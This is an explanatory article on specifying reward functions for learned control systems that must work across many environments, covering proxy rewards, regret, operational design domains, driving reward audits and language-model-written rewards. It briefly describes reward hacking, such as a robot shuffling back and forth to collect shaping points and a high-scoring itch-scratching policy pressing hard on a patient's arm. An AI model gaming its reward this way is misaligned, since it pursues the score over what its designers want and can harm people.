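# Specifying objectives for learned control systems that must work in many environments

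## What an objective, an environment and a deployment range are

Reinforcement learning builds control systems by trial and error. A program receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to maximize the total reward. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles and software agents, mostly where nobody could list the right action for every situation but somebody could, at least in principle, score the results. The scoring rule is the system's objective. A designer usually writes it with a few places in mind. The system then operates in other places, where the same rule may give high scores to behaviour the designer would never have approved.

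Take a robot that carries parcels from a garden gate to the front door. It can go by a short route over the grass or by a long paved one, and its cost is

cost = minutes taken + w × metres of grass crossed

Here w is the number of minutes of delay that the designer would accept to spare one metre of grass. Suppose that at one site the short route takes 4 minutes and crosses 20 metres of grass, while the paved route takes 8 minutes and crosses none. The short route then counts as 4 + 20w minutes and the paved route as 8, so the robot should take the paved route if w is above 0.2 and the short route if w is below 0.2.

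### Environment, policy and return

An environment, in the technical sense, is everything about the situation except the scoring. It has a set of states (where the robot is, whether the gate is open), a set of actions, and dynamics, which are the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) calls this a controlled Markov process, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a world model. Adding a reward function makes it a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

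A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions: a = π(s) in the simplest case, or a probability for each action. "Always take the paving" is a policy. A reward function R gives a number to each state, action or transition, and a cost is just a negative reward. The return is the sum of those numbers over an episode (one delivery, say):

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full, which works as long as episodes end. The value V(π, E, R) is the average return of policy π in environment E under reward function R.

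The discount γ is part of the objective because changing it can change which route the robot takes. In the garden, with γ at 0.9 per minute, the time penalty is 3.4 for four minutes of travel and 5.7 for eight, so the difference between the short route and the paving falls from 4 to about 2.3. If the grass lies evenly along the short route, the w at which the robot switches to the paving drops from 0.2 to about 0.13. A robot with w = 0.15 therefore takes the paving instead of crossing the grass, even though w hasn't changed. The garden figures below all use γ = 1.

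### Features, true and proxy rewards, regret

The robot's cost is an example of a reward that is linear in features. A feature φ is a measurable quantity, and the reward for a whole trip is a weighted sum:

R(trip) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For the robot, the features are minutes and metres of grass, with weights −1 and −w. This form usefully reduces the objective to a short list of exchange rates, which people can read and argue about. Its drawback is that it penalises the twentieth metre of grass as much as the first. It can't represent damage to a lawn that recovers from one crossing but not from fifty, unless the designer adds a feature for wear.

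The true reward is the function that would fully express what the designer wants, but nobody has written it down. The designer instead writes a proxy reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the designer's task as a problem with four parts: the true reward, the environment the designer has in mind, a set of proxies to choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy. A good proxy leads to behaviour with a high true reward in that environment, regardless of the results in any other.

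Their example is a robot whose designer expects lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, which works in every environment she considers. But her proxy reward doesn't properly penalize lava, so when the robot encounters lava on the quickest route to the target, it drives through it.

Regret measures the damage. It is the true return of the best policy in an environment minus the true return of the policy actually used:

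regret(π, E) = V(best policy, E, R) − V(π, E, R), with R the true reward

Abel and colleagues call a policy nearly optimal, or ε-optimal, if the same gap is no more than ε. For the garden robot, suppose the true w is 0.4 and the designer wrote 0.25. A second site has the same short route, but its paved route takes 10 minutes.

| | Grass route, cost under the proxy | Grass route, true cost | Paved route, either way | Route taken | Regret |
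|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 9 | 12 | 8 | paved | 0 |
| Second site | 9 | 12 | 10 | grass | 2 |

The same error in w is harmless at the first site but makes each delivery at the second worse by the equivalent of two minutes. Any w above 0.2 produces the desired behaviour at the first site (these values make up the site's feasible reward set), so a test there could never reveal the mistake.

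Nobody can calculate regret exactly outside an example like this one, because the calculation needs the true reward. Researchers work around this by specifying a true reward in a simulation, hiding it from the agent and scoring the agent's behaviour against it. A low score doesn't prove that the written reward was wrong, because the policy may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even with a flawless reward function.

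### What can vary from place to place

"The robot has moved to a new environment" can mean several different things.

- **The dynamics change.** Rain softens the lawn and the short route now takes 9 minutes. The robot should take the 8-minute paving even if grass costs nothing. What anyone wants is the same as yesterday.
- **The features present change.** A flower bed lies across the short route. The true reward had a weight for flower beds all along, but it made no difference where there were none, and the proxy has no such weight. The lava case is of this kind.
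- **What people want changes.** One owner has a bowling green and would wait an hour to keep wheels off it. The next has rough pasture and doesn't care. The routes, the timings and the grass may be identical.

The objective changes only when what people want changes. In the rain, a robot with the right reward function needs a better policy but not a new reward function. In the flower bed case, the designer's proxy was incomplete and needs repair. In the bowling green case, people want something different, so a reward function that was exactly right for the pasture is now wrong, and the robot can't learn this by driving on the grass.

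The distinction is less firm than this suggests. A designer could add whether the owner minds as a feature, and a single reward function would then cover both owners without any change in the objective. This works formally, but someone still has to find out the answer at each site and give it to the robot, so the practical difficulty remains.

Regulators of automated driving face the same mixture. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a July 2026 proposal for United Nations guidance that covers moving a system to a new area. If the new area falls within the conditions already specified for the system, that specification might not need to change. If traffic laws or traffic behaviour differ from those the system has been shown to comply with, the developer would have to amend the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. Other drivers'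 habits are part of the dynamics and the law reflects what people want, but the proposal treats a difference in either as a reason to amend the safety case.

### The deployment range

The deployment range is the set of environments and conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Most research papers leave it vague, but road-vehicle engineers specify it and call it the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines the term as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function".

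The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published ISO 34503, the current international standard for specifying an operational design domain, in August 2023. It applies mainly to driving automation at levels 3 and 4 on the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The system does the complete driving task from level 3 upwards. At level 5 the domain is unlimited by definition, so there are no limits to specify.

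ISO sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers what doesn't move, such as zones, road types, surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. A definition lists what it includes, what it excludes and what it allows only under certain conditions. Its boundaries should be precise enough that different readers interpret them the same way, so "up to 3 millimetres an hour" is a better entry than "light rain". BSI (2025) has turned its older specification into a guide to applying the ISO standard. ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for automotive simulation and testing, has released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for exchanging such definitions between software tools.

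Real domains vary widely in how much they cover. ASAM gives the examples of a low-speed urban shuttle, which follows predefined routes but must cope with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. The parcel robot's domain might include private gardens with paved paths and mown grass, in daylight, with people and dogs present, but exclude snow and allow grass only when it is dry.

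When the deployment range is written out like this, its operating conditions can be counted. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024) combines three road types with day and night to get six operating conditions, few enough to examine one at a time. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations, which is too many to examine that way.

ISO also separates the design domain, which specifies the system, from the target operational domain, which describes where the system will actually run. The target domain is often larger. ISO accepts that in practice no definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it asks for fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle leaves its design domain. The deployment range corresponds to the design domain. For the robot above, lava was in the target domain but outside the range its designer had imagined.

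None of ISO's three headings covers what the people in a place want. That may be tolerable for a car, because traffic law settles much of it. The parcel robot's owners have no such code, and two gardens with identical entries under those headings could still need different routes because the people there want different things.

### The contextual decision process

A contextual decision process, often called a "contextual Markov decision process", represents the whole deployment range in one model by adding a context variable c to the usual model. Each episode starts with a context drawn from a distribution p(c). The context selects the environment E_c, with its own dynamics and features, and stays fixed throughout the episode. For the robot, c could consist of the site, the weather and the owner.

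With a single reward function R for all contexts, the usual score for a policy is its average value:

J(π) = Σ p(c) × V(π, E_c, R)

Because J is an average, rare disasters have little effect on it. If one delivery in a thousand ends in a loss equivalent to 500 minutes, J changes by only half a minute, and a policy that saves a minute on each of the other deliveries still scores better overall. A designer who finds that unacceptable can score the policy by its worst context instead, but then one very unusual garden may determine how the policy behaves everywhere. If people in different contexts want different things, the reward must also depend on the context, so R becomes R_c.

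An agent's policy can depend only on the parts of c that the agent can observe. The robot has sensors for rain, so its policy can be "paving when wet, grass when dry". It has no sensor for how the owner feels about the lawn. If this stays hidden, the robot must treat both owners alike, and one will get the wrong route.

### Two jobs for one number

Besides specifying the task, reward can help the learner learn it. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, describe this as leaving "bread crumbs" for the learner. A robot rewarded only for reaching the front door may wander for a very long time before it first gets there. A small bonus for each metre of progress towards the door speeds up learning.

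The bonus can also wreck the task. If the robot gains points for approaching the door and loses none for backing away, the best policy may be to shuffle back and forth for ever. That is reward hacking, a good score on the proxy from behaviour that is poor under the true reward. Abel and colleagues point to a safe construction by Andrew Ng and co-workers, potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, such as minus the distance to the door, and pays a bonus on each step of

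γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, so if Φ is zero where the episode ends, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it also holds in any other environment where Φ is zero at the end of an episode.

Designers sometimes deliberately give an agent a reward that differs from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a result by Singh and others that this may be the best choice when the agent has limited abilities. For example, a robot that plans only a minute ahead can't foresee reaching a door that is further away than that, so it may do better with a reward for getting closer to the door. Regret is still calculated from the true reward, whatever reward the robot was trained on.

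Reward has its own limits as a way of stating a task. Suppose an owner will accept a robot crossing the front lawn or the back lawn but not both in one trip, and has no preference among the acceptable trips. Rewards add up, so if crossing either lawn alone incurs no penalty, crossing both incurs none either. No reward function that depends only on the present step can express the owner's rule unless the state records which lawns the robot has already crossed. Abel and colleagues give an abstract case with the same structure and prove that some tasks cannot be expressed exactly by any such reward function. By their definition, a reward function realises a task in a particular environment when the values it produces there respect the task's constraints, which does not guarantee that it realises the task in any other environment.

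## Writing one reward function by hand for several environments

Most designers who need one reward function for several environments find it by trial and error. They choose its weights, then either train a policy or, if the dynamics are known, use a planner to compute the best route directly. They look at what the robot does in each environment, change the weights where they dislike the result, and start again. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, call this joint reward design, in which the designer picks a representative set of training environments and looks for a single reward function that gives the right behaviour in all of them. They write that correcting the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another.

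Suppose the parcel robot has to work at three sites. The long route never crosses grass, and the designer knows which route she wants at each site.

| Site | Short route | Long route | Route wanted | Required w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 4 min, 10 m of grass | 9 min | long | above 0.5 |
| Park | 6 min, 20 m of grass | 26 min | short | below 1 |
| Garden | 5 min, 5 m of grass | 12 min | long | above 1.4 |

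The last column comes from comparing the two costs as before: on the campus, for example, 4 + 10w against 9.

The designer starts with w = 0.3, and the robot cuts across the campus grass. She raises w to 0.7, which fixes the campus and keeps the park right, but in the garden the short route still has a total penalty of only 8.5, against 12 for the long one. At w = 1.5 the robot behaves correctly in the garden, but in the park it takes 26 minutes to go around grass it should have crossed. She tries 1.2 as a compromise and gets both the park and the garden wrong. No value can work, because w would have to be below 1 for the park and above 1.4 for the garden. She could easily miss this while watching the robot, since most of her changes fix something.

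### The feasible reward set

An environment's feasible reward set is the set of reward functions that produce the desired behaviour there. The campus's set is every w above 0.5, and the park's is every w below 1. Joint reward design means looking for a reward function that belongs to every environment's set. Any w between 0.5 and 1 works in both the campus and the park, but no value in that range works in the garden.

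With more features the sets have more dimensions, but the idea is the same. Write Φ for the list of feature totals over a trip and w for the list of weights. A judgement that one trip is at least as good as another then puts a linear condition on the weights:

w · (Φ(better trip) − Φ(worse trip)) ≥ 0

Each condition cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary and keeps one side. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, define the feasible set as whatever survives all the cuts, and they pool conditions from several environments simply by applying them all. If the designer wants a whole policy π and not just one trip, there is a condition for every state s and every alternative action b:

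w · (μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the average discounted feature total from taking action a in state s and following π from then on.

Because these conditions use "at least as good", weights of zero always satisfy them, but a reward of zero everywhere makes all routes equally good and so can't guide the robot's choice. If the designer may choose the weight on minutes as well as the weight on grass, zero for both is the only pair that satisfies the conditions at all three sites. The robot's cost function avoids this by fixing the weight on minutes at 1. A designer can also require each preferred trip to score better by a small margin. A linear program (a standard method for solving sets of linear conditions) will then either find suitable weights or establish that none exist, which is a better way to discover the problem than more tuning.

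Different weights in the intersection can still produce different behaviour at another site. If the robot never has to visit the garden, w = 0.6 and w = 0.9 both pass every test, but they lead to different routes at a site where crossing 10 metres of grass saves 8 minutes. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some of this ambiguity.

### A second feature

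Why would the designer give up 7 minutes to spare 5 metres of garden, but not 20 minutes to spare 20 metres of park? One plausible answer is that the 5 metres are planted beds, which the robot has been counting as grass. The cost then needs another term:

cost = minutes + w_lawn × metres of lawn + w_bed × metres of bed

The campus and the park still require w_lawn to be between 0.5 and 1. The garden now requires only that w_bed be above 1.4. Setting w_lawn to 0.7 and w_bed to 2 gives the right route at all three sites. If just 2 of the 5 metres were beds and the rest lawn, the garden would require 3 × w_lawn + 2 × w_bed to exceed 7. With w_lawn at 0.7, w_bed would then have to be above 2.45.

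Only one site constrains w_bed, the weight on the new feature, and it sets a minimum but no maximum, so 2 and 20 both pass. At a site where crossing 3 metres of bed would save 10 minutes, a robot with w_bed = 2 drives through the flowers and a robot with w_bed = 20 does not. Adding features makes it easier to fit the sites the designer has, but it leaves the robot's behaviour at a new site less certain. In the extreme case, she could add "metres of grass in this particular garden" as a feature, which would resolve the conflict but would not help the robot in any other garden.

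If the beds are not the real explanation, and the garden has the same turf as the park but an owner who cares more about it, no measurement of the ground will let one reward function suit both sites. To make tuning easier, Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward function for each environment, which was faster and more accurate in their user studies.

### Published rewards for driving

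Reward functions for driving have many more terms than the parcel robot's, and they must work in more varied places. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving depends on region, weather and road type, and argues that researchers give reward design too little attention.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied 10 of them closely. Only 1 of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the study required a good deal of correspondence.

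Knox and colleagues' simplest check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half the journey and then crashes. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the points for progress before the crash outweigh the penalty for crashing.

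A further check asks how much driving the weights accept in exchange for a crash. It adds a third drive, one that reaches its destination, and looks for the probability of success p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

There are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash at that point. The crashing car covers half its route, so the distance per crash is

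(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

A driver is acceptable under a reward function if they travel farther than this distance between crashes. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American's. Even under the strictest, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers do, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

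By the same formula, one reward function can set different safety standards in different environments. Suppose a parked car scores 0, arrival earns 10 points and a crash loses 50. Then p/(1 − p) is 5, so driving scores as well as staying parked even if the car crashes every 55 km on 10 km trips, or every 5.5 km on 1 km trips. Moving the car from long suburban trips to short city ones makes the safety standard ten times laxer, even though the weights are unchanged. If the reward instead gives 1 point per kilometre and a crash still loses 50, the threshold is one crash every 50 km for trips of any length. Both versions look reasonable on paper, and a designer who tests only one trip length may see no difference between them.

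One defence of the small penalties is that a large one teaches a car early in training to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they regard it as a learning problem that shouldn't change the objective. The designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. Their figures include one reward function, out of nine, from a racing video game, where real road safety doesn't matter. They also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training, so the figures are a better guide to the written objectives than to how the trained cars drove.

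Knox and colleagues also found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 papers. These papers rewarded the car for driving in a certain manner, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Such rewards are especially likely to fail in a new environment, because they describe how to drive well in the situations that the designer pictured. A penalty for changing lanes does little harm on an empty road, but it discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

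### Tuning to the learner

Eight of the driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) then observed people designing reward functions this way under controlled conditions.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry. The participants wrote a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues call the participants experts, which slightly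 overstates their experience, since most were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates, but all had studied or used reinforcement learning.

The food and water could be in 12 arrangements, and the reward function had to be right for all of them, so the participants were doing joint reward design on about the smallest possible problem. Of the final reward functions, 83% led to optimal behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

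Under one participant's reward function, the distance between water and food can change which policy is best. The reward per step was 0.5 when the agent was hungry but not thirsty, 1 when it was neither, and −0.05 when it was both. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the walk from water to food takes 3 steps in the easiest arrangement and 9 in the hardest. At a 10% risk of thirst per step, the agent completes the short walk without getting thirsty 73% of the time, but the long one only 39%. The trip is worth the risk when the food is close, but when it is far away, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry and keep drinking for 0.5 a step.

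Such mistakes most often arose because participants seemed to judge each moment separately. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave them rewards to match. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a modest reward for a mediocre condition that it can stay in forever may add up to more than a large reward that it has to travel for. Only 30% of participants said anything to suggest that they had considered this.

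Booth and colleagues also tested whether people had fitted their reward functions to the particular learner they were using. They took the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward function and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest arrangement. They then trained new agents on every reward function those participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier attempt beat the final choice by a wide margin with at least one algorithm. One person abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 over training with the DDQN algorithm and chose one that scored 1,031. The test is fairly easy to fail, because the final choice only has to lose badly with one of the three algorithms, which the participant may never have used.

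The computational experiments are harder to dismiss. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by how well the agents did, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. Kendall's τ between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The scores cover the whole of training, so a reward function that teaches the right behaviour slowly gets a low score. Even so, in a single grid world where the reward function had four numbers to choose, one that looked excellent with one set-up was often poor with another.

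This makes the loop at the start of this section less informative than it seems. When the robot takes the wrong route in the park, the designer often can't tell whether the problem is w or the training. If she changes w to help the robot learn, she also changes the objective at every other site. Knox and colleagues would let her tune a separate shaping reward based on how the agent learns, but change the true reward only when she learns something from the agent's behaviour about what she wants.

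### Reward functions written by language models

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a large language model to automate much of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, shows an actual round on a simulated button-pressing task. The model wrote eight reward functions in code. Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps, and the success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. It kept the best reward function and gave the model a record of how each term in it had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

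Formally, a method like Eureka looks for the reward function R that maximises

F(A_M(R))

where A_M(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces in environment M under reward R, and F scores that policy on the task. The learner is part of the formula, so the search favours reward functions that suit the learner, much as Booth's participants did. The formula also contains only one environment. A joint version would need the average or the worst value of F over all the sites, and eight candidates at three sites would mean 24 training runs per round.

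*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods and finds diminishing returns from further rounds. Its explanation is that most of the generated reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the weights. If that is right, more rounds wouldn't have helped the parcel robot's designer, who needed to add a feature.

Policies that earned high rewards sometimes behaved badly too. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both study authors, but the harm in the scratching task is clear without their judgment.

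In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, took the training runs out of the loop. Their method, EARS, has two stages:

1. Two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list what people might want from the system, drop whatever the system can't measure, and turn the rest into features with a plausible range for each. For pandemic rules, the features might include the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.
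2. EARS invents outcomes by picking random values within those ranges, and asks which of two outcomes is better. The two differ in at most two features. It picks pairs on which the weights still compatible with earlier answers disagree most, and fits the final weights to all the answers.

The second stage narrows a feasible reward set without needing a site where the choice arises. For the parcel robot, a question might be whether a 10-minute trip that crosses 4 metres of flower bed is better than a 15-minute trip that crosses none. The first stage matters just as much. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped it and used the simulator's raw measurements, the score for one insulin objective fell from 0.71 to 0.07.

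The tests of EARS covered pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for diabetes and a fleet of automated cars on a motorway, with two hidden true rewards for each. The score was the trajectory alignment coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which uses Kendall's τ to compare how the written and true rewards rank the same trajectories. The baseline was a language model that wrote the whole reward function directly from a prompt. Both methods received either a plain description of the objective, like one a careful person might write, or a detailed one that another model wrote from the true reward's code. In the EARS runs, a language model answered the comparison questions using the same description.

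| True reward | Direct, plain | EARS, plain | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown: critical cases, strictness, stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Detailed descriptions often did little for the direct method. On the insulin reward based on health risk, the method scored 0.16 with no description of the objective, 0.27 with the plain one and 0.21 with the detailed one, differences well within the noise of three runs. Detail did help when the objective was average speed, where the scores rose from 0.67 to 0.94 to 1.00. A language model may find it easy to turn "make the traffic go faster" into code, but harder to get the relative weights of several goals right at once, even when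 the prompt includes them.

EARS also did poorly on the two remaining true rewards. With detailed descriptions, it scored only 0.32 on the one that adds a penalty for tightening lockdown rules when infections are low, and 0.20 on the one that balances speed against safe distances between cars. Its score on the lockdown reward rose to 0.73 when the answers came from the true reward instead of a language model, which suggests that the features were adequate and the model's answers were the problem. The 0.73 is probably too high, though, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted the simulated answerer to the same trajectories that they used for scoring. They haven't yet tested EARS with people answering the questions, and they don't know how well people can judge imagined outcomes, some of which are impossible.

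## When no single reward function is right in every environment

The parcel robot's designer resolved the conflict between the park and the garden by measuring flower beds separately from lawn. Some conflicts remain no matter what else the designer measures separately. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a correct reward function in each of two environments but no single one that is correct in both.

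Their proof needs a definition of "task" that doesn't mention reward, and they offer three. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, each of which should score higher than any policy outside the set. It can be a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some above others and leaves the rest unranked. Or it can be a partial ordering of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in individual runs), such as "reach the door safely within thirty steps, or else reach the gate within twenty".

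### Finding a reward function or proving that there is none

For a given policy and environment, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted by γ. The policy's value is then

V = Σ R(s, a) × ρ(s, a)

The designer can calculate ρ from the transition probabilities, so only the rewards are unknown, and the value is linear in them. "Policy π should beat policy π′" becomes

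Σ R(s, a) × (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_π′(s, a)) ≥ ε

A linear program finds the rewards that maximise the margin ε. If the maximum is positive, those rewards realise the task; otherwise, no reward function does. These conditions have the same form as the ones on feature weights, except that each state-action pair has its own weight. A failure therefore can't result from choosing the wrong features of the current step.

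An environment with 20 states and four actions has over a trillion deterministic policies, too many to compare each one with the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues compare only those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any other unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and the series must pass through one of the compared policies before it enters the acceptable set. The starting policy therefore scores lower than that compared policy. The procedure runs in polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards must come from a finite list such as 0 and 1.

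Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Ordinary goals can also be impossible to express. An owner who would accept slower deliveries on average to avoid a rare disaster has a risk-sensitive task, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a single reward on the present step can express almost no such tasks.

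When several environments have the same states and actions, the designer pools their conditions as before and solves the linear program to check whether the feasible sets intersect.

### Two environments that disagree

Abel and colleagues' example of an empty intersection has two rooms and two buttons. The agent starts in either room with equal probability. In the first environment, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the second environment, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task in both is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2.

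In the first environment, an agent that does this ends up in room 1 and stays there. In the second, the same presses take it to room 2, and it stays there. If the reward depends only on the room, room 1 must have the higher reward in the first environment and room 2 must have the higher reward in the second, so no single reward function is right in both.

The proof depends on that "only". If the designer gives a reward of 1 for pressing the right button in each room and 0 for anything else, the desired policy gets the maximum reward at every step after the first in both environments, and any policy that presses a wrong button gets less. This kind of reward works for any task with one right action per state, whatever the transition probabilities are. However, it requires the designer to know the right action in every state, and people mostly use reinforcement learning when they don't know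 that.

Abel and colleagues state the restriction and suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions. The following is one such case, though it isn't theirs.

Before it enters a property, a parcel robot sends the owner one of two messages, "I'll leave it outside" or "I'll hand it to you". At the first site, the owner opens the front porch after the first message and the side porch after the second. At the second site, the owner does the reverse. Once in the porch, the robot either leaves the parcel or waits to hand it over, and the episode ends. Both owners want the robot to do what it said it would. A robot that always leaves the parcel should therefore score higher if it sends the first message, and a robot that always waits should score higher if it sends the second.

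Let m₁ and m₂ be the rewards for sending the messages, L the reward for leaving the parcel in a given porch and W the reward for waiting there. The first site requires

m₁ + γL(front) > m₂ + γL(side)

m₂ + γW(side) > m₁ + γW(front)

Adding the two lines cancels the message rewards and leaves

L(front) − W(front) > L(side) − W(side)

At the second site the porches are swapped, so the same steps give the opposite inequality, and the two can't both be true. Letting the reward for a message depend on which porch opens doesn't help, because those terms cancel within each site. But it is easy to write a reward function for either site alone. At the first, the designer gives a reward of 1 for leaving the parcel in the front porch and 1 for waiting in the side porch.

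The conflict arises because the robot's state in the porch includes its location but not what it promised. At each site, you can infer the promise from the robot's presence in the porch, but the promise at one site is the opposite of the promise at the other.

A designer who needs only one honest routine can avoid the problem. She gives a reward of 1 for the first message and 1 for leaving the parcel in either porch, so the best policy at both sites is to promise to leave the parcel and then leave it. But if a jammed latch stops the robot from putting parcels down, it has to wait in the porch, and it still gets more reward for promising to leave the parcel, which it can't do. The ranking of second-best policies therefore matters whenever something may prevent the robot from following the best one.

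### Giving the reward more to go on

One fix is to include the site's identity in the state, so that waiting in the side porch can have a reward of 1 at the first site and 0 at the second. The pooled linear program then splits into one program per site, and it succeeds whenever each site has a reward function that is right for that site. But the robot must be able to identify its site, and the fix doesn't help at other sites, just as a feature for one particular garden doesn't help elsewhere.

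Letting the reward depend on the past works better here. The designer gives a reward of 1 if what the robot does matches the message it sent. This rule doesn't mention porches, so it is right at both sites and at any other site where the robot sends such messages. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that arbitrary history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

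A reward machine stores only the history that the task needs. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them after each step, and a rule that sets the reward from the internal state and the latest step. The parcel robot's machine needs three internal states: no message yet, promised to leave the parcel, and promised to hand it over. If the designer treats each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state, the reward becomes an ordinary one again, and standard algorithms apply. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that this works without knowledge of the transition probabilities, since a simulator can run the machine alongside the environment. The policy must also track the machine's state.

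### Writing the task in logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing tasks that unfold over time. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the car is at a petrol station", using operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". "Visit a petrol station exactly once" becomes "the car is not at a station until a step when it is at one and after which it is never at one again". The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

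A logical formula appeals to a designer with many environments because it refers to labels instead of particular states. "Never enter a flower bed" means the same in every garden, as long as the robot can recognise a flower bed in each. But most learning algorithms need a reward, so Alur and colleagues ask which formulas can be translated into a reward that works for all transition probabilities. Any policy that maximises this reward must also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula, whatever the probabilities are. Such a translation would give one reward for all environments with the same states and actions.

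With discounted rewards, no such translation exists even for "eventually reach the goal". Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door, and γ is 0.99 per minute. The direct route takes a minute but wrecks the robot one time in ten, so its expected discounted reward is about 0.89. The other route is safe, but it has a gate that opens with a probability of only 0.1% each minute. The robot is certain to arrive eventually, yet the expected discounted reward is only about 0.09. A high enough γ would make the safe route score higher, but for any γ below 1, a slow enough gate would reverse the ranking again. Alur and colleagues prove that every discounted reward has this problem, even one that depends on the entire history. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the designer, who may well prefer the direct route to a wait of many hours. In that case, "eventually reach the goal"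 did not describe her objective correctly.

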